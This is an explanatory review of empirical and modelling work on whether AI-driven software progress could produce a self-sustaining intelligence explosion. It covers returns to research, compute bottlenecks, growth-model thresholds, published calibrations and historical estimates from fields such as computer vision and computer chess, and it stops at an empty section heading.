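# Empirical methods for studying software-driven AI takeoff and recursive self-improvement

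## What a software intelligence explosion is and which quantities decide it

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI progress keeps accelerating through better software alone, without more computer chips or human researchers. It would come from a feedback loop in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill ask how much faster AI progress would go if a million AIs, each better than the best human AI researcher, all worked on advancing AI. Some researchers expect several years of progress to fit into one. Others expect a speed-up but think the loop will stall, because new algorithms get harder to find or because research needs chips that nobody can make quickly. *AI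 Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that the field remains divided on this question.

### Self-improvement, automation and explosion

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems contribute to the development of more capable AI systems, which then contribute more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term in this broad sense, which covers cases where humans still do almost all the work, cases where AI does all of it, and cases where the gains soon peter out. It doesn't require a program to rewrite its own code. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists routes that include better training data and a division of labour among many AI agents, as well as better code and designs.

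Others define recursive self-improvement much more strictly. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Favaro and Clark reserve the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and they write that Anthropic has not reached that point. Because definitions vary so much, two people can agree on the facts about a company and still disagree about whether it has "recursive self-improvement". In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that almost any technology qualifies under the loosest definition. They instead use self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate of AI technology rises as the technology improves, while outside inputs such as human labour and computing power stay fixed.

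Full automation of AI research is the special case in which AI systems carry out every task, from choosing the question to testing the finished model. Self-improvement does not necessarily lead to full automation, or full automation to an explosion. AI can take over the coding and the running of experiments while people still choose which problems matter, and that arrangement could last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that a growing AI share of the work does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of improvement. Full automation would probably speed up progress, perhaps greatly, but the faster pace could then hold steady or decay. An explosion also does not strictly need full automation, since the condition that Cunningham and colleagues use holds human labour constant but does not require it to be zero.

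In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, Good reasoned, this machine could design still better ones, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) pointed out that this inference needs a further premise, which he named the proportionality thesis: gains in intelligence must bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose a 10% gain in intelligence allows only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5% in the one after, with each gain half the last. Every machine designs a better one, yet the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers noted that the thesis could also fail because intelligence has a ceiling, or because more intelligent systems need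 not be better designers. Good's conclusion therefore depends on an empirical claim about the size of returns, which has to be measured.

### Software, hardware and three uses of compute

Hardware progress means better chips and more of them. Software covers nearly everything else that makes AI better: algorithms, training data, fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to particular uses) and scaffolding (the surrounding program that lets a model use tools or work in steps). Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give two reasons for focusing on software first. AI systems are improving quickly at the kind of work that produces software advances, and a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas a better chip takes years of manufacturing and construction. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson add a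 policy reason in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking chips, so they would miss an acceleration that needs no new chips.

Even with a fixed number of chips, AI companies can vary how they divide their computing power, or compute, among three uses. They use training compute for a model's final training run, experimental compute to test ideas beforehand, and inference compute to run finished models, including any that act as researchers.

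The split matters because automation would affect these uses very unevenly. Forethought estimates that the compute used to train a frontier model in 2025 could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Chan and colleagues expect that once models reach expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands of people. Research labour would very suddenly become abundant while experimental compute would not, and much of the disagreement about a software intelligence explosion is about how much this imbalance matters.

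### Returns to research

In Eth and Davidson's toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, after which the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the workforce doubles each time. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three last 2 months, 1.5 months and just over a month, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. The tipping point between slowing and accelerating progress is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

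Economists describe the same contest with a law of motion that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in whole economies:

dA/dt = δ × A^(1−β) × F^λ

Here A is software efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, F is research effort and δ is a constant. Researchers often measure A by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. The exponent λ, usually at most 1, captures crowding, meaning that researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.5, doubling research effort raises dA/dt by only 41%. The exponent β captures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 1, every doubling of software efficiency halves the growth rate that a given research effort can sustain.

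The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort quadruples efficiency. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 in the fizzle and about 1.7 in the explosion. Researchers can estimate r before any automation happens, because when software efficiency and research effort both grow at constant rates, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

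Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that AI supplies the research effort and that better software yields proportionally more AI labour from the same chips. F is then proportional to A, so dA/dt is proportional to A^(1+λ−β). The growth rate rises with A if λ exceeds β, that is, if r is above 1, and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. With β = 1 and a first doubling of six months, the calculation is as follows.

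| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 21 months | 121 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 1.7 months | 35 months |

A modest difference in r therefore determines whether ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take ten years or three. Ho and Whitfill's ranges for r include values above and below 1.

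At r = 1.2 the formula reaches infinity after about 46 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes such a thing literally. Some limit would intervene first, and the formula only has to fit a stretch of the path to be useful. (Ord also writes r for the whole exponent 1+λ−β, which passes 1 at the same point as λ/β but otherwise takes different values.)

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but the pace depends on λ and β separately. If λ is 1 and β is 1.25, r is again 0.8, yet each doubling takes 19% longer than the last instead of 15%. Progress can also be fast when r is below 1. By Forethought's calculation, if the first doubling after full automation took one month and r were 0.7, software would still improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year, before the slowdown became obvious. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for any AI-driven acceleration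 that compresses years of advances into months or less, so a single large jump in speed could qualify even without self-sustaining acceleration.

### When compute is the scarce input

So far F has stood for AI labour alone, but research also needs experiments, which need chips. Economists define the elasticity of an output with respect to an input as the percentage change in the output when that input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If research effort has an elasticity of two thirds with respect to experimental compute, 10% more compute yields between 6% and 7% more research effort.

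An elasticity describes small changes around the present mix of inputs. A software intelligence explosion would change the mix enormously, so it also matters how easily one input replaces another. The standard tool is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula:

F = [a × L^ρ + (1−a) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

L is research labour, human or artificial, K is experimental compute, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. The parameter ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes: enough labour can make up for limited compute, so F grows without limit as L grows. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits F.

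How tightly it does so depends heavily on σ. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through the case ρ = −0.2, a σ of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI labour would speed up software progress by at most about 30-fold. If both inputs start at 1 with equal weights, the labour term vanishes as L grows without limit, and F approaches (1/2)^(−5), or 32 times its starting value. The same calculation gives a ceiling of 2 for σ = 0.5 and about 1,000 for σ = 0.91. Establishing that compute and labour are complements would therefore leave the size of the possible speed-up very uncertain. The difference between 0.83 and 0.91 would be hard to detect in noisy data, but it raises the ceiling from about 30-fold to about 1,000-fold, which most people would call an explosion.

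Ho and Whitfill point out, though, that if sustained growth needs both inputs and experimental compute stays flat, F ends up proportional to compute, and no value of r can sustain an explosion. They also consider the borderline case σ = 1, the Cobb–Douglas formula F = L^(1−ε) × K^ε, where ε is the elasticity with respect to compute. More labour then always helps, but less than it would if compute grew too, and the threshold becomes (1−ε) × r > 1. With ε at about two thirds, their rough figure for AI companies, r would have to exceed 3.

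Another key question is whether K really stays flat when the number of chips does. Eth and Davidson observe that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. But ideas that work in small models may fail in large ones. Suppose only experiments near frontier scale, the size of training run behind the most capable current models, are informative. Then developers spend each efficiency gain on making the frontier model better, informative experiments need as much compute as ever, and a company can run no more of them than before. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from training runs with less than a thousandth of its compute, which suggests that small experiments can be informative, but predicting how a known method scales is easier than finding out whether a new one scales at all. Chan and colleagues judge the evidence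 on the whole question mixed, which seems fair.

### What the evidence must pin down

The worked example assumed that doubling A doubles research labour. This is exactly true if A measures the efficiency of running models, since the same chips can then run twice as many copies. It may not be true if A measures training efficiency, because the gain is then a more capable model, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in capability is worth. Ho and Whitfill ask whether being twice as smart is as good as having twice as many researchers, and find very little data either way. Ord similarly objects that simpler models of the explosion describe an efficiency explosion, in which AI workers become more numerous but no more intelligent. Ord regards this as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on raising intelligence.

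Let research labour grow as A^c, where c expresses how much better software adds to the research workforce. With the number of chips fixed and the Cobb–Douglas formula in force, acceleration sustains itself when

c × (1−ε) × r > 1

The evidence has to establish the returns to research (r), the dependence on compute (ε, or σ in the general case) and the contribution of more capable AI to research (c). A good estimate of one is of little use without the others, because they combine as the product r × (1 − ε) × c. If r is 1.5 and ε is 2/3, for example, the product is 0.5 when c is 1, and progress slows. When c is 2, the product is exactly 1, which is the threshold. If σ is below 1, ε cannot be treated as constant, because the remaining share of labour's contribution shrinks towards zero as more AI workers share the same chips.

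This inequality leaves out some obstacles. Chan and colleagues mention training data that could run short, research tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that can take three months or more no matter how many AI researchers there are.

### The case for experiments

Until 2025, work on these unknowns consisted mostly of theory, conceptual argument and statistics on historical data. Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what those methods can offer with the existing data. Estimating r requires a measure of research effort, and counts of published papers are a common proxy. But progress in one field also depends on effort in others. For example, language models rely on "residual connections", a design feature that owes much to computer vision research, which a count of language papers leaves out. Data on research output are also limited, because most fields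 have only a single average growth rate rather than a year-by-year record.

They are just as wary of the Jones law. Jones wrote it for economies in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year, while a software intelligence explosion would multiply the research workforce by orders of magnitude within a few years. The formula also sets no limit on how much work can be done in parallel, so with enough AI researchers it predicts almost any amount of progress almost immediately. Ho and Whitfill argue that infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a leading figure behind the first GPT models, could not produce infinite progress in five minutes, because some experiments have to finish before others can begin.

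Companies that bought more chips also hired more people and collected better data, so it is hard to tell from the historical record alone which of these produced the gains. Experiments can help separate them because the researcher chooses the algorithms, the data and the amount of compute. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing how much of past software progress came from better data, assigning compute budgets to researchers at random, and checking whether algorithms that help small models also help large ones. Even clear results would be open to dispute. For example, if better data explained most of the gains, that might count against a software intelligence explosion, but AI systems can also generate and filter data, so they might still drive the feedback loop by improving the data.

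They claim only that experiments are the best source of further evidence, and they expect no experiment to "solve" the question. A precise estimate of r is of little use if the formula that contains r is wrong, and tests at frontier scale need a frontier company's compute. They also think observation will remain useful, for instance to find out whether software advances come mainly from laboratories with a lot of compute or from the same few people repeatedly.

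A commenter on the essay liked its scientific spirit but suspected that existing machine-learning research already covers most of the data one would want. The commenter proposed studying the real tasks that AI would have to take over and what stands in the way: how much data the systems need, how well they generalise, whether they can keep learning on the job, and whether enough recordings of humans doing these tasks exist to train on. The suspicion seems too hasty, since ordinary machine-learning papers are written to show that a method works and seldom measure how much progress a unit of research effort produces. The proposal is sound, but knowing the barriers would mainly help to predict when AI could do all of AI research, and a fully automated laboratory can still fail to produce an explosion. The barriers do bear on the explosion if some tasks stay hard to automate, because those tasks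 could hold back everything else. Chan and colleagues report a lack of empirical data on which tasks those will be and how strongly they would limit progress.

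## What growth models say must be measured

Growth models turn the claim that AI will speed up its own development into an inequality whose terms researchers can try to measure. Cunningham and colleagues published the most explicit version in September 2026. They extend the Jones law to account for AI systems now doing some of the research.

### From a loop to a condition

In the basic model, better algorithms and training compute together produce more capable AI, which then helps human researchers find better algorithms. There is also a shorter loop, in which the existing stock of algorithms affects how hard the next one is to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the equivalent loop is far too weak to sustain growth by itself, so steady progress has needed ever more researchers.

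The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose 1% more algorithmic efficiency makes models 2% more capable, and 1% more capability speeds up algorithm discovery by 0.3%. The loop through capability then has a strength of 0.6. If the shorter loop adds 0.3, the total is 0.9, and the growth rate slowly falls. If the total is above 1, the growth rate rises without extra people or chips.

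To bring in data, Cunningham and colleagues assume that human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute all feed into a single quantity, research effort, and that algorithms improve only through it. This lets them use the record of human research to estimate what AI research would yield. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes:

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

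Both responses are elasticities. The inequality has the same form as r × (1−ε) × c > 1, with the two responses replacing (1−ε) × c. The advantage is that it's enough to know how much total research effort rises when models improve, which a company could find out by experiment. Nobody has to work out how human labour, AI labour and chips combine, or how many extra researchers a gain in intelligence is worth.

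### A threshold of 15% per point

In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and so do research staff and experimental compute. The returns to research are therefore 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Across models, the index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, or about 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling training compute. To turn the slope into an elasticity, they define capability as e to the power of the ECI score. A different scale would change both responses but not their product.

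That leaves the response of research effort to capability, x, for which they have almost no direct evidence. They therefore calculate how large x must be for 1 × 6.5 × x to exceed 1, which is above about 0.15. Each additional ECI point would then have to increase research effort by roughly 15%. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

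The past two years suggest a smaller gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that they got four times as much done with AI as without it. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point. For the loop to sustain itself over that period, the same 16 points would have had to bring a nearly twelvefold gain.

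Even 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure very likely overstates the true uplift, and faster workers do not speed up research proportionally when experiments also take chips and time. But they expect that recent points brought more than earlier ones, so the latest step could be above the threshold even if the two-year average is below it. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but do not rule out that it soon will be.

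The conclusion also depends strongly on how fast algorithms improve. The figure of threefold a year comes from an estimate for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from large collections of text. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates for other scales, and for all software progress together, that range from well below threefold to tenfold a year. The table shows their calculation for four of these rates, with everything else unchanged.

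| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point | Uplift needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% | 19-fold |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% | 9-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% | 3-fold |

At tenfold growth, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%, and the conclusion reverses. The reversal occurs at about sevenfold growth. Two other corrections would work against it. If the true uplift were twofold, the gain would be about 4% per point, which is below the threshold even with tenfold growth. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Accounting for faster growth in effort would lower the returns to research and raise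 the threshold again.

Research spending provides a separate, rough check. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, the share it spends on an input equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. The response to capability is then the share spent on inference compute to run AI researchers, multiplied by a factor for how much one ECI point is worth in extra copies. Cunningham and colleagues derive a factor of 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, a company would need to spend just over half its research budget on inference compute to reach the 15% threshold. At 0.15, even the whole budget would fall slightly short. Companies don't publish this share, but it is probably still low. The check therefore supports the conclusion that the loop is too weak, although the factor combines two studies that used different tasks and older models.

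Progress could still accelerate with a software loop below 1. Better AI models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and in an extended version of the growth model these economic loops can raise the total above 1. The resulting acceleration would not be a software intelligence explosion.

### Capability and efficiency as separate conditions

Standard growth models treat a large enough number of weak researchers as a substitute for a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, GovAI, 2026) argues that these models therefore imply that enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than the field's most celebrated researcher. Tadepalli avoids this implication by dividing research into many tasks that must all be done. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of work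 AI does per unit of inference compute on the tasks it can do.

Neither kind of progress can sustain an explosion alone. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans hold everything back. At Tadepalli's central value for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61, the most that research output can reach is

human research labour × (human-only share of tasks)^(−2.56)

Unlimited AI labour would raise output at most about sixfold if half the tasks are automated, and at most about 370-fold if 90% are. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same AI workforce over more tasks, and total output cannot exceed the combined supply of human and AI labour.

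In the long run the slower of the two governs the pace, so an explosion needs both of these ratios to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research labour

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / (0.39 × growth of research labour)

The 0.39 is 1 minus the elasticity of substitution. When tasks can replace one another more easily, this number is smaller and the capability condition is easier to meet, because the remaining human-only tasks hold back the rest less.

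No public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli uses time horizons to infer the share that only humans can do. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than the horizon and none that is longer, and that research hours are distributed across task lengths as they are in METR's test suite. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Tadepalli credits 46% of horizon growth to software and the rest to compute, which gives capability returns of 3.45.

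That figure is based on limited data. Only 15 of the measured tasks take people longer than four hours, the range that determines the 60%, and METR's tasks are tidier than real research. The conclusion that capability is improving fast enough seems more reliable than the number. If the fit starts at one hour instead of four, capability returns fall to about 1.4, which is still high enough.

Efficiency returns exceed 1 by a much smaller margin. The central estimate is that efficiency grows at 0.92 a year in logarithmic terms and research staff at 0.86, which gives returns of 1.07. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four published estimates that range from 0.09 to 1.17, with half the weight on the falling price of running models at a fixed level of performance. The highest estimate alone would give returns of 1.36, and the lowest would give 0.1. Including experimental compute in the measure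 of research effort would lower the central estimate of returns to 0.8.

Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both conditions together | 1.07 (the lower of the two) | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

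An explosion occurs in 49% of the draws, but Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion, since the ranges only span the published evidence. The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck holds up better, because efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of draws. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%. Explosions occur in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

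Faster efficiency progress also reverses the conclusion of the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. Their calibration requires measuring the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, whereas Tadepalli's study requires measuring the compute needed to run one. The two can diverge, for instance when a developer trains a smaller model for longer to reach the same capability with less compute per use.

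Tadepalli's model omits experimental compute, which many sceptics consider the main obstacle, so its result shows only whether AI labour could sustain its own contribution to the process. The model also never reaches full automation, because some tasks remain human-only at every level of technology. It treats an AI with better judgement than any human about which ideas to pursue as merely more efficient at that task, which probably understates what such an AI could do.

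### Why the forecasts disagree

Forethought's simulation, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025), extends the model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* with an initial jump in speed and a ceiling on how good software can get. It begins at full automation, with 30 AI systems replacing each human researcher. Each system is as capable as the human and thinks 30 times as fast. Software progress then becomes 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Returns to research start between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and decline to zero as software approaches the ceiling, which is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away.

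Davidson and Houlden estimate a roughly 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and a roughly 20% chance that more than ten years would. They define a year of AI progress as a year at recent rates from software and compute combined. They assume that each has contributed half, so three years of AI progress equals six years of software progress.

Most of that result comes from the assumed initial jump in the pace of software progress. If software progress stayed at its new pace, a sixfold jump would be enough to produce three years of progress in one year, and a twentyfold jump would be enough to produce ten. Under the range that Forethought assumes, the chances of jumps at least that large are about 60% and 17%, almost the same as the simulation's results. The feedback loop makes a clear difference over shorter periods. The chance of three years of progress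 in four months is about 21% at a constant pace and 41% in the full simulation. The evidence for the assumed jump includes a survey of five researchers, interviews, a simple growth model and thought experiments. Davidson and Houlden call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers.

Their value for the returns to research also involves a good deal of judgement. They start from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, double it because a more capable model is worth more than extra copies of the old one, and raise it to about 4 to include improvements made after pretraining. They then reduce it to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer exploit larger hardware, and to 1.2 because some easy gains will be gone by then. Without the doubling for capability, the same adjustments give about 0.6,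 and progress slows down instead of speeding up. They also give a separate estimate of 1 to 2 that counts only improvements in how efficiently models run, but it leaves out the three downward adjustments.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, reached a far more sceptical conclusion in a guest post on the blog Noahpinion in September 2026. He calculated that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, the loop has a strength of 1 × 6.5 × 0.087, or 0.56, so it would have to be only about 1.8 times stronger. Naam emphasises the gap between benchmarks and real research, where AI systems still need human help with tasks far shorter than their benchmark scores suggest. He still expects very rapid progress and, at some point, autonomous self-improvement, but doubts that self-improvement would run away without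 a major conceptual breakthrough.

The disagreement is partly about timing. Cunningham and colleagues and Naam estimate the loop as it works now, with people still doing or directing most of the research, while Forethought describes a loop with no people in it. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by just under 50% on the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use, but doubles it on Forethought's median assumptions, because AI supplies all of the labour. Both could be right for the period they describe, so a weak loop today is only limited evidence against an explosion after full automation. It would be more useful to measure how quickly the effect of efficiency on research effort grows as AI takes over more tasks.

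The rest of the disagreement is about quantities that matter in either period: how fast efficiency improves, whether experimental compute counts as research effort, and how many extra workers a smarter model is worth. Tadepalli's approach reduces the last problem but doesn't remove it, because within each task it still treats doing the task better and doing it more cheaply as the same thing.

### Where the equations may fail

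All these models extrapolate far beyond the data. Estimates of the returns to research rely on steady growth, which an explosion would end. Forethought assumes a 900-fold increase in research labour at the moment of automation, but the historical data come from a workforce that grew at most two- or threefold a year. Tadepalli's two conditions describe how growth behaves in the very long run, and progress could speed up or slow down for years before then.

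Growth models handle parallel work especially poorly, as Ho and Whitfill pointed out for the Jones law. Forethought includes a penalty for it: at the median, doubling the number of researchers who work at the same time makes progress only 23% faster. But the penalty never caps the gains, so a million times as many researchers would still speed up progress about 60-fold. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that experiments show much smaller gains. Extra agents help solve many problems sooner, but their benefit on harder problems shrinks very quickly and may stop altogether. The evidence is still sparse, as Naam acknowledges, and the post's introduction mentions a possible counterexample in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and which many people credit to a large swarm of agents.

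Each trip around the loop also takes time. Ord calls this the generation time and shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time rapidly shrinks towards zero. Progress could still be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a related limit from a model with a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use for infections, which has its own threshold of 1. However much research a company does, an extra gain in capability can multiply by at most that number in each development cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the gain grows at most 2.25-fold in a year. Forethought's results barely changed when it tested a variant in which developers use some of their software gains to shorten training runs, but that variant lets training time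 keep shrinking for as long as progress accelerates.

Another simplification is to treat the elasticities as constant. If they change, the condition for acceleration can hold now and fail later. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of model training than others, which could produce a "growth spurt" that then stalls. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one free would halve the total cost, with no further gains possible. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, chip-level code that already runs at 50% of the maximum possible speed can get only twice as fast.

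Progress may also be scale-dependent, meaning that the benefit of an algorithm grows or shrinks with the amount of training compute. If recent advances help mainly in ever larger training runs, better algorithms will eventually stop helping on a fixed stock of chips. Scale dependence would also undermine the assumption behind the 6.5, that better algorithms and more compute have equal effects. But researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large training runs because they kept getting more chips. With a fixed supply, they or AI systems might look for different ones. Cunningham and colleagues raise both possibilities, and we can't tell from past data alone what researchers would have found with a fixed supply of chips.

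A single capability score also hides the difference between narrow and broad abilities. Recursive self-improvement requires only the abilities that help improve algorithms. AI could become extremely good at tasks whose results are quick and easy to check, such as making training code faster or proving theorems, and remain mediocre at much other work. Algorithmic efficiency could then grow faster while the effect on the wider economy stayed modest. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and Naam likewise expects superhuman AI in the areas that are easiest to verify.

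Narrow abilities might not be enough to keep the self-improvement loop going. Choosing a promising research direction or inventing a new architecture takes judgement that is hard to check, and AI that only optimises existing methods could run out of things to optimise. A narrow system could also produce broader gains, for example by finding a way for models to learn from far less data. Measurement is difficult because an average over many benchmarks can rise through skills that research hardly uses. Ideally, studies would estimate how research effort responds to particular abilities, but present data barely allow an estimate for the average.

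The speed of progress is also an unreliable measure of the loop's strength. Burtsev shows that more people or chips can produce fast progress in a system below the threshold, while a system that has just crossed it may look ordinary for some time. Several companies can even form a self-amplifying system together when none of them is one alone, because they learn from each other's advances. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee, recounts that in November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Such a doubling could be a one-time step to a faster pace or an early part of a compounding process. To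 distinguish the two, researchers would have to estimate, over several generations of models, how much each one adds to research and how much harder the next improvement is to find.

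## Estimates from the historical record

The simplest way to estimate r, the returns to research, from the historical record is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. It is hard to decide what to count as efficiency and what to count as effort, and defensible choices give values of r both above and below 1.

### Counting authors and papers

In computer vision, the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares that rate with growth in the number of people who had published papers on the subject. Efficiency grew at 0.92 a year in logarithmic terms and the number of authors at about 0.64, so the ratio of efficiency growth to author growth is 1.45. This ratio can be high even when progress is slow. In linear programming, an older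 branch of optimisation, efficiency took more than six years to double, but the number of authors grew by only about 7% a year, so the ratio is 1.5.

A ratio of two averages comes without error bars, so Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference to estimate the uncertainty in r. They began with very vague assumptions about λ and β, the exponents in the Jones law, and updated them on each field's growth. Before they looked at any data, their 90% interval for r ran from 0.03 to 37.5. For computer vision, a single observation (the total gain over the period) narrowed it to between 0.8 and 2.4. Much of that precision comes from the initial assumptions, which already treated steady exponential growth as typical. The intervals also don't account for the chance that the Jones law is wrong or that the number of authors is the wrong measure of effort.

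Ho and Whitfill later applied the same method to counts of papers and added language models. The table gives both sets of results and a separate estimate for computer chess.

| Field | Measure of effort | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
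| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Solvers for logic problems | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer chess | Tests run | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |

Every central estimate except the one for chess is above 1, but only two of the intervals are entirely above it. Chess also has by far the best data. The open-source chess engine Stockfish has a public record of its playing strength at 255 points in time, which Erdil and colleagues converted into compute savings. They measured effort by the number of tests that volunteers' computers ran each day to check proposed changes.

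Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year while the number of tests grew by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the 0.83 that comes from fitting the whole record. The division is only valid in a steady state, and Stockfish was not in one. With an r of 0.83, tests that grow by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. Stockfish temporarily improved much faster than that, partly because it adopted a small neural network in 2020, so dividing the rates overstates the returns. Estimates for the other fields could have the same error, because each field has only an average growth rate. The chess estimate also measures the returns to running more experiments, which may differ from the returns to hiring more people.

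*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Eth and Davidson, makes a broader comparison using many kinds of algorithm. The algorithms' efficiency on large problems improved by a median of 28% a year, while American programming jobs and computer-science degrees grew by roughly 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second would put r at about 4, but Eth and Davidson advise treating that estimate with particular caution.

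Their best guess for AI software is an r of about 1 to 4. This starts from the estimates for separate fields and allows up to a doubling for improvements made after pretraining, and plausibly another doubling for capability gains that efficiency measures miss. They then lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 to account for fixed compute. These adjustments are judgements, and if the first counts better fine-tuning and scaffolding as output, it must also count the people who work on them as input. The final range extends from half of 1 to twice 1, so it does little to settle whether progress would speed up or slow down.

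### Counting staff and compute at a company

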